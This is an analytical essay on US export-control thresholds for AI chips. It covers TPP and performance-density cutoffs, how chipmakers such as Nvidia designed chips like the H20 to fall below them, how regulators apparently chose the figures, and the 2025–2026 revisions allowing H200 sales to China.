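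To match the TPP of 1,000 H100s, a buyer would need about 10,000 chips just below the floor. Each chip would need its own package, memory, power supply, cooling and space on a board.

Ten L2 cards, for example, have nearly the same TPP as one H100. Together they have three times the H100's memory (240 GB versus 80 GB) and nearly the same memory bandwidth (3,000 GB/s versus 3,350 GB/s). But each L2 exchanges data with other cards through a standard slot at about 64 GB/s, a fourteenth of the H100's NVLink speed.

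This matters because chips that share a matrix multiplication often produce partial results that they must add together. In a common method, each of *n* chips sends 2(*n* − 1)/*n* times the size of the final result. Going from four chips to ten raises the amount each chip sends from 1.5 to 1.8 times that size, while its share of the arithmetic falls from a quarter to a tenth. Unless the links are fast or the programmers can overlap communication with computing, the processors spend more of their time waiting.

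Buyers of large chips also have to divide big models among chips, though among fewer of them. Meta's Llama 3.1 model with 405 billion parameters takes up about 405 GB at 8 bits per parameter, too much for five H100s to hold. Developers therefore already have software for dividing a model, and replacing each large chip with several smaller ones makes them use it more heavily.

Small dies also have advantages. If defects occur at random on a wafer and average one per ten square centimetres, about 44% of 826 mm² dies will have none, compared with 81% of dies a quarter of that size. This advantage is smaller in practice, because makers can disable the faulty parts of a large die and sell the rest. Four small square dies also have twice the total edge of one large square die with the same total area, which leaves more room for the memory and link circuits that usually sit along the edge.

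*Chiplet Cloud* (2023), a proposal for serving language models from large numbers of small chips, searches for the design with the lowest total cost per token. Smaller dies are cheaper to make but add communication between chips, so the search balances die size against memory capacity, memory bandwidth and the number of chips. A designer could therefore choose small chips for commercial reasons, even without export controls.

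Nvidia's B30A, which has one of the B300's two dies and about half its performance, gives some idea of what a modest split costs. *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China*, from the Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, estimates that matching an American training cluster would cost 20% more with B30As and 50% more with Hopper chips, the H100's generation. IFP expects the Chinese government to subsidise at least part of such extra costs. However, the B30A is still a very large chip with fast links, and its TPP of about 30,000 is far inside the upper tier. Cutting the B300 into 38 pieces would add much more than 20% to the cost.

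Buyers who put enough small chips in one place may also be subject to the Bureau of Industry and Security's supercomputer control, which can require a licence even for chips outside 3A090. The control defines a supercomputer as a system that reaches 100 petaflops (100,000 TFLOPS) with 64-bit numbers, or 200 petaflops with 32-bit numbers, within 41,600 cubic feet. An L4 reaches about 30 TFLOPS at 32 bits, so roughly 6,600 of them in that space would reach the 32-bit limit. But a designer could leave most of the 32-bit and 64-bit circuits out of a chip meant only for AI, and a buyer could then install many more without reaching either limit. The control also applies only if the exporter knows that the chips are going into such a system.

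### Spreading the computing over more silicon

A maker can also respond in the opposite way, by keeping the chip large and reducing its performance until the density is low enough. The rules then allow a higher TPP per package, but the maker has to use more silicon. These are three ways to get a total TPP just below 4,800 from data-centre chips outside both tiers:

| Packages | TPP of each | Minimum area of each | Minimum total area |
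|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | just below 4,800 | about 3,000 mm² | about 3,000 mm² |
| 2 | just below 2,400 | about 750 mm² | about 1,500 mm² |
| 3 | just below 1,600 | none | none |

With three packages, the rules set no minimum area, so the total area depends on the performance density the maker can achieve. The total would be about 800 mm² at the A100's density and about 250 mm² at the H100's.

The silicon area a chip needs per unit of TPP is 1 divided by its performance density. At a density of 3.2, each unit takes 0.31 mm², about six times as much as in an H100. Nvidia's H20 uses roughly this much silicon per unit, since its die is the same size as the H100's but it has only 15% of the TPP. The H20 may cost Nvidia less than its die area suggests, because Nvidia can use dies with too many defects to sell as H100s. Memory and packaging also make up much of an accelerator's cost, and lowering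 the density does not by itself make them more expensive.

A designer starting from scratch could save money by using an older process. *Defying Moore*, an article in Communications of the ACM, puts the price of a 5-nanometre wafer at 2.11 times that of a 12-nanometre one. If yields were the same, a 12-nanometre chip with a density of 3.2 would therefore cost about 2.9 times as much in silicon per unit of TPP as the H100, rather than six times. Processes at 12 nanometres generally use FinFETs, so the whole die would count towards the area used to calculate density.

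Chinese developers have made good use of large chips with reduced performance. According to IFP's *The H20 Problem*, H800s and H20s made up the vast majority of the Nvidia chips used for DeepSeek's V3 and R1 models. Both chips have large dies and fast memory.

The low density cutoffs can also affect chipmakers who are not trying to avoid the controls. A central processing unit (CPU), the general-purpose processor in a server, uses much of its area for work other than AI arithmetic. CSET's *A Growing Yard* identifies 13 Intel Xeon data-centre CPUs that appear to be eligible for the notification route, which for a data-centre chip means the lower tier. CSET could not calculate the density of some other chips because it could not find their die areas.

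### Getting more from a chip within the limits

A chip with a capped TPP can still get better at running AI models. In *Chip Architectures Under Advanced Computing Sanctions*, Princeton computer architects Ning and Wentzlaff (2025) identified which chip features the US rules limit, then searched for designs that comply. For inference, the use of a language model after training, their best designs were 4% faster than a restricted baseline device in the prefill stage and 27% faster in the decoding stage.

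In prefill, the model processes the whole prompt at once, so the chip can use each weight it reads from memory for many tokens. In decoding, the model produces its answer one token at a time and has to read the weights again for each one. *Prefill vs. Decode Bottlenecks* (Atmer, Yao and colleagues, 2025) therefore describes prefill as limited by computing and decoding as limited by memory.

When an H100 runs a model with 70 billion parameters, stored at 8 bits, for a single user, each token requires about 140 billion operations. These take 0.07 milliseconds at the chip's peak speed, but reading the 70 GB of weights takes about 21 milliseconds, so memory speed limits decoding. For a prompt of 2,000 tokens, the arithmetic takes about 141 milliseconds and reading the weights still takes only 21, so computing speed limits prefill. By the same calculation, an H20, whose memory runs at 4,000 GB/s,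 would decode slightly faster than the H100 but take almost seven times as long to process the prompt. Arithmetic matters more in decoding when the chip serves many users at once, because it can read each weight once and use it for all of them.

Ning and Wentzlaff probably found so much more room for improvement in decoding because TPP caps the arithmetic that prefill depends on, while neither TPP nor density caps the memory bandwidth that decoding depends on. This is consistent with *A Hardware Evaluation Framework for Large Language Model Inference*, an earlier paper from the same group, in which Zhang, Ning and colleagues (2023) found that more computing power speeds up prefill but barely helps decoding.

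The density rule may even encourage designers to improve decoding. A designer who needs a larger die to lower the density can fill the extra area with cache and memory connections. But the cache uses energy, and in simulations by Atmer and colleagues, total energy use in both stages depended mainly on the amount of SRAM on the chip.

The 4% and 27% gains come from modelled designs and are better evidence about capped chips in general than about the density test. Ning and Wentzlaff considered limits on interconnect speed as well as on TPP and density, so their study also covers the kind of test BIS used in 2022.

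They propose that regulators start from a chip's architecture and limit particular design features as well as the existing performance measures. Designs with the same theoretical computing performance can run the same model at very different speeds. In the best case, adding these limits made the range of speeds among the permitted designs 42.4 times narrower than limiting theoretical performance alone. The most useful feature to limit is likely to depend on the task. Memory bandwidth is an obvious candidate for decoding but would be a much weaker indicator of prefill speed.

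Ning and Wentzlaff also want to distinguish data-centre chips from other chips by their architecture. The current distinction depends partly on marketing. Regulators could then specify gaming chips that are inherently poor at AI, and makers could sell them freely. The L4 and RTX 4070, which have the same die design, would no longer be classified differently. But exporters would have to know more about a chip's internal design, and some already have trouble finding its die area.

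Ning's doctoral thesis, *Computer Architecture Under Economic Constraints*, describes the current rules as seemingly counterintuitive given how architects normally design chips. For example, architects usually try to get more performance from each square millimetre, but a designer who has to stay below a density cutoff may be better off getting less.

### Whether a 12-nanometre chip can keep up

The density test is based on the assumption that buyers lose something by settling for low-density chips. *Defying Moore* questions how much they lose by considering whether AI chips made on a 12-nanometre process could match those made on newer ones.

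The article first estimates the benefit of a newer process on its own. It divides a model's running time into work limited by arithmetic, by memory bandwidth and by delays too short for the chip to fill with other work. Moving from 12 to 3 nanometres fits 6.7 times as much computing circuitry into the same area and lets it run 2.165 times as fast, so arithmetic speeds up by a factor of 14.5. Memory bandwidth stays the same, because makers can attach the same memory to either chip. For language models, the article takes the shares as 64% arithmetic, 26% memory and 10% delays. If delays shrink with the square root of the extra circuitry, a factor of about 2.6, the overall speedup is:

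1 ÷ (0.64 ÷ 14.5 + 0.26 ÷ 1 + 0.10 ÷ 2.6) ≈ 2.9

In this example, TPP and performance density would both rise 14.5-fold but the model would run only 2.9 times as fast, so a large difference in density can come with a much smaller difference in useful speed.

The result depends heavily on the shares of time entered into the formula. The article also reports that a speech-recognition program measured on Nvidia's V100, a 12-nanometre chip, spent 80% of its time on arithmetic. Entering that program's shares gives a speedup of about 4.5. Holding memory bandwidth constant also favours the older process, because makers of newer chips usually add faster memory. US controls on high-bandwidth memory make that harder for a Chinese designer.

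The second part of the article models a specialised 12-nanometre architecture called Galileo. It leaves out much of what makes a GPU flexible, including large stores for temporary values and 64-bit arithmetic, and sends data directly to the parts of the chip that need it. One version, G7, has about the same peak speed as the A100. The other, G5, is close to the maximum size of a conventional die and competes with the plug-in version of the H100.

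| Modelled chip | Speed at 16 bits (TFLOPS) | TPP | Die area | Performance density | Training speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| G7 | 324 | about 5,200 | 498 mm² | 10.4 | 2.2 times the A100's |
| G5 | 590 | about 9,400 | 830 mm² | 11.4 | 1.1 times the H100's |

The training speeds are averages over a standard set of AI programs. For inference, G5 was 2.5 times as fast as the A100 and 1.4 times as fast as the H100. G5 was slower than the H100 at training BERT, the language model in the set.

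Both designs would be in the upper tier, so using an older process does not by itself keep a chip outside the controls. G7 has a higher performance density than the A100, even though its process is two generations older. Its density is more than four times that of the V100, which is made on a process of the same generation as G7's.

These figures are weaker evidence about real chips, because nobody has built either version. The article compares a model of Galileo with measured results for Nvidia's chips, and says software is a major obstacle for any new architecture. US restrictions also apply to 12-nanometre processes, because the controls on chipmaking equipment cover logic chips at 16/14 nanometres or less.

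Galileo also makes splitting look more attractive. Cutting G7 into four would give chips of about 125 mm² with a TPP of about 1,300 each, all outside both tiers. The uncut design is more than twice as fast as the A100, so the four pieces could lose half their speed to communication and still roughly match the A100. The article models only a single chip, but it cites earlier work in which perfect communication between chips would have improved performance by 10% to 40%. However, the A100 dates from 2020, and matching the TPP of one B300 would take about 46 of these pieces.

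## Choosing where to set the cutoffs

Whether splitting a chip is worthwhile depends on the exact cutoffs, and BIS has never published its reasons for them. Its October 2023 rule states the purpose of the controls but doesn't explain how that purpose led to the figures 4,800, 5.92, 3.2, 2,400 and 1,600. The chips on sale at the time explain some of these choices much better than others.

To set a cutoff, a regulator can list the chips on the market, decide which ones the control must cover, put the cutoff slightly below the weakest of those, and check what else it would cover. If that includes too many harmless products, the regulator can raise the cutoff or add a second condition that exempts them.

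### The A100 and the figure of 4,800

These are the main Nvidia and AMD data-centre chips that customers could already buy when BIS wrote the October 2022 rule. The figures come from published speeds and published or estimated die areas.

| Chip | TPP | Performance density |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia T4 | 1,040 | 1.9 |
| Nvidia V100 | 2,000 | 2.45 |
| Nvidia A10 | 2,000 | 3.18 |
| Nvidia A40 | about 2,395 | 3.8 |
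| Nvidia A30 | 2,640 | 3.20 |
| AMD MI210 | about 2,900 | 4.0 |
| AMD MI100 | about 2,950 | 3.9 |
| Nvidia A100 | 4,992 | 6.04 |
| AMD MI250 | about 5,800 | 4.0 |

The A100 was the weakest chip that the government had privately told the two companies to stop selling to China. The 4,800 cutoff is 3.8% below the A100's TPP, and the old interconnect cutoff of 600 GB/s was exactly its link speed. The government's notice to Nvidia had already used the A100 as its benchmark, so the 4,800 cutoff was almost certainly based on that chip too.

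Any cutoff between about 2,950 and 4,992 would have divided these chips the same way. One advantage of 4,800 is that it corresponds to a round number, 300 TFLOPS at 16 bits, but a chip designed to stay just under it can have 96% of the A100's TPP. A cutoff of 3,000 would have covered the same existing chips and limited new designs to about 60% of that TPP.

The narrow margin hardly mattered in 2022, because Nvidia could keep the A100's full speed and slow its interconnect instead. It mattered more once BIS dropped the interconnect condition and kept the TPP cutoff of 4,800. An A100 slowed by 4% has a TPP of about 4,790 and a density of 5.80, both below the upper tier's cutoffs. Without the lower tier, an exporter could have sent that chip to China with no licence or notification.

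### Explanations for 5.92

The density cutoff of 5.92 looks odd beside the other cutoffs, which suggests that BIS derived it from a particular chip. Rhodium Group's *All In*, a November 2023 research note, points out that the cutoff is slightly below the A100's density of 6.04, and 98% of that density is 5.92 to two decimal places.

Other ways BIS might have derived the 5.92 cutoff fit less well. Dividing a TPP of 4,800 by the area of a full-sized die gives 5.81 with the A100's area, 5.90 with the H100's and 5.59 with the largest area a conventional die can have. The cutoff is also not a simple multiple of the other density cutoffs, since it is 1.85 times 3.2 and 3.7 times 1.6.

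If BIS had also wanted to keep the pieces of every chip it restricted in 2022 in the upper tier, it would have needed a density cutoff of about 4.0, because of AMD's MI250. The MI210, which is in effect half of an MI250, falls in the lower tier, whereas half of an A100 would fall in the upper one. BIS therefore seems to have kept the A100 as its benchmark.

The density threshold made no difference to Nvidia's A800 and H800, although officials said it would capture them, according to Export Compliance Daily. Each chip has a TPP above 4,800, so removing the interconnect condition was enough to cover it. The law firm Simpson Thacher (2023) cites a filing from the day of the rule in which Nvidia listed both among the chips covered.

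The A100 is the best explanation for 5.92, but the round 2% margin is little evidence of how BIS did the calculation, because 1% or 3% would have looked just as round. One practical reason for a margin is that people may disagree about a die's area. A chip with the A100's TPP stays at or above 5.92 until its area exceeds 843 mm², 17 mm² more than Nvidia's figure for the A100.

The performance density cutoff of 5.92 affects only data-centre chips with a TPP between 1,600 and 4,800. Among the Nvidia chips of the time, the L4 seems to be the only one that it put in the upper tier. In *Wafer Wars*, an analysis for the newsletter SemiAnalysis, Patel, Xie and colleagues (2023) were surprised by this because they considered the L4 well below the level that even advocates of strict controls wanted to restrict. The cutoff therefore mainly affected chips that companies had yet to design.

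### The lower cutoffs

The density cutoff of 3.2 is just above the densities of the A30 (3.196) and the A10 (3.18). BIS could have chosen it to exempt the A10, which is outside both tiers, but probably not to exempt the A30, which the lower tier's other test covers anyway.

BIS may instead have chosen 3.2 simply because it is twice 1.6. Any value from 3.2 up to about 3.8 would have given the same result for every chip in the table. The next chip up with a TPP under 2,400 is the A40, which has the same die design as the A10 but runs about 20% faster, which puts it in the lower tier.

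The TPP cutoffs of 2,400 and 1,600 are a half and a third of 4,800. BIS may have been thinking about buyers who replace one restricted chip with two or three smaller ones. The cutoffs also correspond to 150 and 100 TFLOPS at 16 bits, so BIS may have just picked round speeds. Nothing in the rule supports one explanation over the other.

CSET, which checked more than 100 chips against the 2023 rule, infers that officials wanted to lower the TPP cutoff from 4,800 to 1,600 because they worried about Chinese companies using weaker chips in larger numbers. In its account, the lower cutoff alone would have covered discontinued data-centre chips and gaming chips that the government did not want to control, so officials added the density and data-centre tests to exclude them. The V100, a 2017 chip that falls outside both tiers only because of its low density, fits this account well.

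CSET thus treats density as a rough measure of how advanced a chip is, while BIS presents it as a way to stop buyers from substituting many small chips for a large one. The two accounts are compatible, because BIS's explains why it wanted to control smaller chips and CSET's explains how it chose which ones. Only BIS's account is an official statement.

The cutoff of 1.6 is the hardest to explain, because it can exempt only packages with more than 1,500 mm² of silicon. BIS may have meant to exempt large server CPUs, but the Intel Xeons that CSET identified appear to fall in the lower tier rather than being exempt.

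### What BIS said about its aims

The Bureau of Industry and Security wrote that the new cutoffs were necessary to control chips that fell below the 2022 limits but were still useful for training advanced AI with military applications. It described the lower tier as chips that a "sufficiently well-resourced actor" could use to train large AI systems.

This description does not lead to any particular number, because an actor with enough money can make up for weaker chips by buying more of them. In ChinaTalk's *New Export Controls!*, a discussion recorded just after the rule came out, Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis said that OpenAI had trained GPT-4, its leading model at the time, on about 20,000 GPUs. If those were A100s, a buyer could match their combined TPP with any of the following:

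- about 38,000 A30s, which are in the lower tier;
- about 42,000 of Nvidia's H20s, which are outside both tiers;
- about 62,000 chips with a TPP just under 1,600, which are also outside both tiers.

A company that could afford 38,000 A30s could probably afford 42,000 H20s, and the H20 has faster memory and links. The H20 therefore belonged in the lower tier by BIS's own description, but the cutoffs exempt it.

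BIS wrote that after the 2022 rule it had "engaged extensively" with its technical advisory committees, which include industry experts, to revise the parameters of 3A090. It had also consulted them before that rule, but said that national security had required it to act quickly. It thought a six-month delay would have given Chinese buyers time to stockpile equipment and components.

Outsiders can't easily follow that advice. A commenter asked BIS to publish the policy justifications for its electronics and computer controls, or at least to show them to the committees. BIS replied that it tries to share such background with the committees, particularly in closed sessions. The reasoning behind the 5.92 cutoff may therefore exist but not be public.

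BIS also asked for comments by 18 December 2023 on how to refine the parameters so that they would cover only chips that raise concerns about training large AI systems, and on how to define more precisely which chips are not for data centres. The request is question 5 in the rule, although an earlier passage refers to it as question 6.

### A proposed exemption for chips that cannot join large clusters

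In the same rule, BIS also asked for technical ways to stop buyers from using controlled chips together in large numbers. It suggested that it could exempt products with such a limit from 3A090 and 4A090, however powerful the chips were.

BIS's example is a product containing up to 256 AI accelerators, along with CPUs and network cards. The chips inside could exchange data at high speed, but communication with anything outside the product would be limited to 1 GB/s in at least one direction. To enforce this, each device might prove its identity to the others with a cryptographic signature, using a secret key stored in tamper-proof circuitry. A device from outside the set would have no valid key, so a buyer couldn't add it to the fast network.

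Limiting one direction may be enough because chips that train a model together must both send and receive results. A buyer could still load data into the product quickly if only its output were limited. For a model with 405 billion parameters, such as Meta's Llama 3.1, one full set of updates at 16 bits is 810 GB, and sending it at 1 GB/s would take more than 13 minutes. Standard training methods exchange updates after every step, so a developer would gain little or nothing by joining two such products.

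How much a single product could do depends on its chips. Meta needed about 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations to train Llama 3.1, which would take 256 H100s about 12 years at 40% of their peak 16-bit speed. DeepSeek-V3 needed far less computing, about 2.8 million chip-hours on H800s, or about 15 months on 256 of them. The exemption would therefore have ruled out Llama 3.1 in practice but only delayed DeepSeek-V3. Its effect would also weaken as chips improved (a B300 has nearly four times the TPP of an H100) and as developers found training methods that exchange updates less often.

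The idea is a much stricter version of the interconnect condition that BIS was removing in the same rule. The A800 could exchange data with other chips at 400 GB/s, so thousands of A800s could still work together. In BIS's example, 256 chips would share a 1 GB/s connection.

A limit like this matches the stated concern more closely than TPP does, because it directly limits the size of the cluster. It would let a hospital or a university buy fast chips without giving a large AI developer the means to build a training cluster. But a successful physical or software attack on the lock would turn an exempt product into unrestricted chips after the exporter had shipped it. BIS asked for proposals that would be hard to circumvent, and for estimates of their cost, timing and likely demand. The current tests for placing a chip in a tier do not take such a lock into account.

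### Too strict or too loose

Industry's objections began with the 2022 rule, on which BIS received 43 comments. A member of Congress passed on a constituent's complaint that the rule was too broad. The constituent said it would keep basic American products out of the market and let foreign suppliers, including Chinese ones, replace them. Another commenter warned against restricting sales of consumer technology worldwide, and others expected foreign manufacturers to redesign their products to avoid American parts. But BIS's summary of the comments lists no objection to the 4,800 threshold. The complaints about 3A090 were mostly about how to calculate the number for a given chip.

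BIS replied that it had kept the controls as focused as it could. It said it had meant to restrict "key gateway items" that Chinese companies needed but could not make themselves, and it asked the public for information about what they could make. This condition matters because a cutoff set below what Chinese factories can supply reduces American companies' sales without depriving Chinese buyers of much. Patel, Xie and colleagues thought the 2023 cutoffs were already that low. They noted that Huawei's Ascend 910, a Chinese accelerator from 2019, exceeded the new limits, so a successor made in China would outperform anything Nvidia could legally ship there.

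They objected to the rule's consequences but thought it closed most of the loopholes. A month before the revision, another SemiAnalysis article, *China AI & Semiconductors Rise* (Patel, Ahmad and Xie, 2023), had declared the 2022 controls a failure. In the ChinaTalk discussion, Patel called the new version "near perfect" at closing the gaps, while the analyst Doug O'Laughlin found it smart but "draconian". *Updated October 7 Semiconductor Export Controls*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, concluded that the revision significantly changed how the controls worked without a major departure from their original purpose.

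*Wafer Wars* predicted on 24 October 2023 that Nvidia could not get around the rule even with a completely new design. It said the density limit would force Nvidia back to something like the V100, and that no compliant chip would run large language models efficiently. Sixteen days later, Patel, Nishball and Xie (2023) were surprised to report in *Nvidia's New China AI Chips Circumvent US Restrictions* that Nvidia had samples of the H20, L20 and L2 and would begin mass production within a month. They expected the H20 to be over 20% faster than the H100 at running language models.

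The first article was nearly right about the numbers. The H20's TPP is only 18% higher than the V100's, and its performance density 19% higher. But the article wrongly assumed that a chip this slow at arithmetic would be a poor one. The H20's memory is more than four times as fast as the V100's, and the rule does not limit memory speed. O'Laughlin had made a similar error when he described a "memory bandwidth restriction" as the hardest part of the rule to get around. BIS had set the cutoffs with training in mind, where arithmetic matters most, and left chips that are useful for inference unrestricted.

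The H20 weakens the claim that the cutoffs gave the whole Chinese market to rivals, since Nvidia still had a product that customers wanted. It equally weakens the claim that the cutoffs were sound, because it was outside both control tiers while the L4, a 72-watt card with slow memory, was in the upper one. Critics who think the controls are too strict can cite the L4, and those who think they are too loose can cite the H20. Moving the cutoffs up or down would not have satisfied both groups, because the cutoffs rank the two chips in the wrong order for most AI work.

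Much of the later debate is about whether to restrict chips at all. CSIS's *The Limits of Chip Export Controls in Meeting the China Challenge* argues that lost sales reduce the money American companies have for research, and that the controls have pushed China towards self-sufficiency. ICLE's *US Export Controls on AI and Semiconductors*, a 2025 brief from a law-and-economics research centre, says the answer depends on timing. Denying China chips could matter a great deal if AI with great military and economic value arrives within a few years, but if that takes a decade or more, China may have its own chips by then. Both arguments bear on how much commercial cost a regulator should accept when deciding how far below the A100 to set the cutoff, though neither favours a particular value of TPP.

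### Bright lines and discretion

On 2 December 2023, a few weeks after the H20 became public, Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo told a defence forum in California that if a company redesigned a chip around a "cut line" in a way that let China do AI, "I'm going to control it the very next day" (Martin, 2023, *'We cannot let China get these chips'*). Fierce Sensors' *Raimondo calls out Nvidia, others that sell AI chips to China* reports that she wanted industry to work from the government's national security goal.

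Nvidia replied that it was following the government's "clear guidelines", according to Tom's Hardware's *US govt warns that sanctions swerving GPUs will fall under their control* (2023). Nvidia took the cutoff to mean that the government had decided to allow any chip below it, while Raimondo took it as evidence of the government's purpose, which a company could violate even with a chip below the cutoff.

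A bright-line cutoff is useful because people outside the government can apply it. A distributor can classify a chip from its datasheet and die area without asking BIS, and two distributors with the same chip should get the same answer. This saves work for BIS, which has few resources. In the same speech, Raimondo put its budget at $200 million and asked Congress for more. The cutoff is still easy to misread because it combines TPP and performance density. The Council on Foreign Relations describes Nvidia's H200 as having nine times more processing power than the thresholds permit. That implies a maximum TPP of about 1,600, but the H20 was below the thresholds with a TPP of 2,368.

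The drawback of a fixed cutoff is that chip designers know exactly where to stop. Some product will appear just below any cutoff, so the existence of the H20 does not by itself show that BIS chose badly. A better test is whether the government can tolerate large numbers of the best chip that fits below the line. BIS could have applied this test before publishing the rule by working out the most useful chip Nvidia could make from the H100's die with a TPP under 2,400. That chip would have been very similar to the H20.

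With discretion, regulators don't need to foresee every design, and threats like Raimondo's are meant to make companies hold back without a new rule. Rhodium Group read the October 2023 rule as a warning to chipmakers not to bother developing powerful chips for China, because those chips would eventually be restricted too. That risk is serious for a company starting a new design but much smaller for one that can cut down a chip it already makes. Nvidia's three new products all used existing die designs. The A800 was on the market for about a year before BIS restricted it, and the H800 for about seven months. The government did not restrict the H20 until 2025. Patel, Xie and colleagues estimate that Nvidia shipped hundreds of thousands of A800s and H800s to China. Sales on that scale can easily justify a cheap redesign, even if the company expects to lose the market later.

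Discretion also creates problems for companies that want to comply. Jordan Schneider, host of ChinaTalk, complained that BIS should have recognised the problem with the 2022 rule about ten months earlier and warned Nvidia not to spend engineering time on chips for China. A private warning would have been quick and easy, but such warnings reach only the companies that officials think to call, and they leave competitors and investors unsure what officials will allow.

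In practice, BIS uses both. The published cutoffs sort the great majority of chips, the notification tier lets officials judge individual sales of chips just below the upper cutoffs, and the government can write to a company about a particular product, as it did with Nvidia and AMD in August 2022. This division is reasonable because thousands of exporters need a rule they can apply themselves, while only a handful of companies can redesign a leading AI chip. The letters are best suited to a chip like the H20, which passes every published test but is plainly useful for the work BIS wants to restrict. However, a letter binds only the company that receives it, so a rival can keep selling a similar chip until the government writes to it too or changes the cutoffs.

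## Adjusting the cutoffs as chips improve

A cutoff tied to the A100 gets stricter every year relative to the best chips on sale. When BIS set the cutoff at 4,800 in 2022, the forthcoming H100 had a TPP about 3.3 times as high. Nvidia's 2025 chip, the B300, has a TPP 12.5 times the cutoff.

A regulator can leave a cutoff alone, add another measure or raise the cutoff. The US government kept the 2023 tiers, sent letters in April 2025 restricting two chips for their memory and link speeds, and in January 2026 set a second, much higher limit below which it will consider licensing exports to China.

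### How fast chips outgrow a fixed cutoff

Del Sozzo and colleagues found that the dense 16-bit speed of Nvidia's data-centre chips grew by about 62% a year from the mid-2000s to 2025, doubling every 1.43 years. At that rate, TPP would rise 11-fold in five years if the bit length stayed the same. From the A100 to the B300, TPP rose 12-fold. Calculated from 16-bit speed alone, it rose eightfold, and the rest of the increase came from faster 4-bit arithmetic. Nvidia's Rubin generation, formally launched in January 2026, has an advertised 4-bit training speed of 35,000 TFLOPS, which gives a TPP of 140,000, or 29 times the cutoff.

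Memory size and bandwidth grew more slowly, doubling every 3.3 to 3.4 years. At that rate, bandwidth rises less than threefold in five years, so a memory cutoff would need revising less often than one based on TPP.

Leaving the cutoff unchanged as chips improve widens the American lead without any new rule. But ordinary products eventually reach the cutoff, as the RTX 4090 gaming card did in 2022. Chinese chips eventually reach it too, and refusing a licence then deprives the buyer of less. Restrictions also give the countries they target a strong incentive to develop alternatives. Del Sozzo and colleagues cite Britain's early controls on textile machinery, which failed to keep the technology from rivals in America and Europe.

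Between 1996 and 2002, the United States raised the limit for civilian sales of computers to countries such as China from 7,000 to 190,000 million theoretical operations per second, because ordinary computers kept exceeding it. Setting the limit for AI chips at a fixed share of the best chip's TPP would avoid repeated decisions. A tenth of the B300's TPP would be 6,000, and a tenth of Rubin's would be 14,000. The relative gap would stay constant, but China would get better chips every time American buyers did.

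### The April 2025 letters

A new measure makes sense when a chip below the cutoff is still very useful, as Nvidia's H20 was. The H20 was outside both tiers but had 4,000 GB/s of memory bandwidth. AMD's counterpart for China, the MI308, was a cut-down MI300X that was also outside both tiers.

On 9 April 2025 the US government told Nvidia that it needed a licence to export the H20 to China. Nvidia said in a securities filing that the requirement also covered any chip that matched the H20's memory bandwidth, interconnect bandwidth or a combination of the two. The government said it was concerned that the chips might end up in a Chinese supercomputer. AMD disclosed a similar requirement for the MI308. Nvidia warned of charges of up to $5.5 billion and AMD of up to $800 million.

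Neither company published exact limits, but Intel gave some to its Chinese customers. According to the Financial Times, Intel told them that a chip would need a licence if it had any of the following:

- total DRAM bandwidth (the rate at which data moves between a chip and its main memory) of 1,400 GB/s or more;
- input/output bandwidth of 1,100 GB/s or more;
- a sum of the two of 1,700 GB/s or more.

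The H20's memory bandwidth is nearly three times the first limit, though its links add up to about 1,030 GB/s, just under the second. Nvidia's L20, with memory at 864 GB/s, is under all three limits. The 2023 cutoffs treated the two chips alike. The letters restricted only the H20, which is better at running language models.

Nvidia seems to have designed its next card for China to the same limits. Reuters reported that the card, the RTX 6000D, had a memory bandwidth of 1,398 GB/s. Adding a measure had brought the H20 under the controls, but it also gave designers another limit to stay just below.

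Becher's *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China* recounts that the administration reversed its restriction on the H20 after three months and assured Nvidia that it could resume shipments. In August 2025 Nvidia and AMD agreed to give the US government 15% of their revenue from H20 and MI308 sales to China. By then Chinese officials were discouraging companies from buying the H20, and Nvidia sold only about $50 million worth in the quarter that ended in October. AMD sold about $390 million worth of MI308s to China in the last quarter of the year.

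### The January 2026 limits

In December 2025 President Trump said he would allow sales of the far more powerful H200 to approved Chinese customers. The Bureau of Industry and Security put this into effect on 15 January 2026. It now reviews an application case by case, instead of presuming it should be denied, if the chip has a TPP below 21,000 and total DRAM bandwidth below 6,500 GB/s and the applicant meets a list of conditions.

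Under the rule, the 2023 tiers still determine which chips need a licence, so the H200 remains in 3A090.a and Nvidia can't ship it to China without one. The January limits determine how BIS will treat a licence application.

| Chip | TPP | Memory bandwidth | Below both January 2026 limits? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 (server-board version) | about 15,800 | 3,350 GB/s | Yes |
| Nvidia H200 | about 15,800 | 4,800 GB/s | Yes |
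| AMD MI300X | about 20,900 | 5,300 GB/s | Yes |
| AMD MI325X | about 20,900 | 6,000 GB/s | Yes |
| Intel Gaudi 3 | about 29,400 | 3,700 GB/s | No |
| Nvidia B30A | about 30,000 | about 4,000 GB/s | No |
| Nvidia B300 (GB300 version) | 60,000 | 8,000 GB/s | No |

BIS names the H200 and MI325X as examples but does not explain how it chose the limits. The MI325X's 16-bit speed of 1,307.4 TFLOPS gives it a TPP of 20,918, which is 0.4% below the limit of 21,000, while the H200 is about 25% below. BIS almost certainly set the TPP limit to fit the MI325X. Intel's Gaudi 3 exceeds the limit because Intel advertised 1,835 TFLOPS at 16 bits, even though the chip's memory is slower than the H200's.

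Del Sozzo and colleagues estimate that allowing exports of the H200 cut the TPP gap between the best American chip and the best exportable one from 23.6-fold to 3.54-fold. This is the same gap as under the 2022 test, because the H200 has the same arithmetic speed as the H800. The gap in TPP per dollar fell from 5.16-fold to 2.57-fold. If the H200 is compared with Rubin instead of the B300, the TPP gap is already about ninefold.

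### Conditions on the sale

The new policy applies only to exports from the United States to users in China or Macau. BIS still applies a presumption of denial to applications to send H200s to China directly from Taiwan, where TSMC makes them, or to a Chinese company's subsidiary in a third country.

Exports of a product to China and Macau may not exceed 50% of what American customers have received. This is measured in shipments in the rule's introduction and in aggregate TPP (the TPP of all the chips added together) in the regulation, but the result is the same for a single product. The American total is counted from the product's launch to the date of the application, so the allowance grows while American customers keep buying the chip and stops growing when they move on to a newer one.

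This cap also discourages companies from designing chips specially for China. A product with no American sales has an allowance of zero, so a company could not use this route for a new chip with a TPP of 20,999 unless Americans bought it too. BIS's summary also limits the policy to chips that were commercially available in the United States when it published the rule, but the amended regulation does not repeat that condition.

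Other conditions address what happens after delivery. The applicant must describe the buyer's physical security and list any remote users in China and seven other countries. If the buyer rents out computing power, the applicant must verify that the buyer won't transfer the weights of models trained on the chips to undisclosed users without BIS's authorisation.

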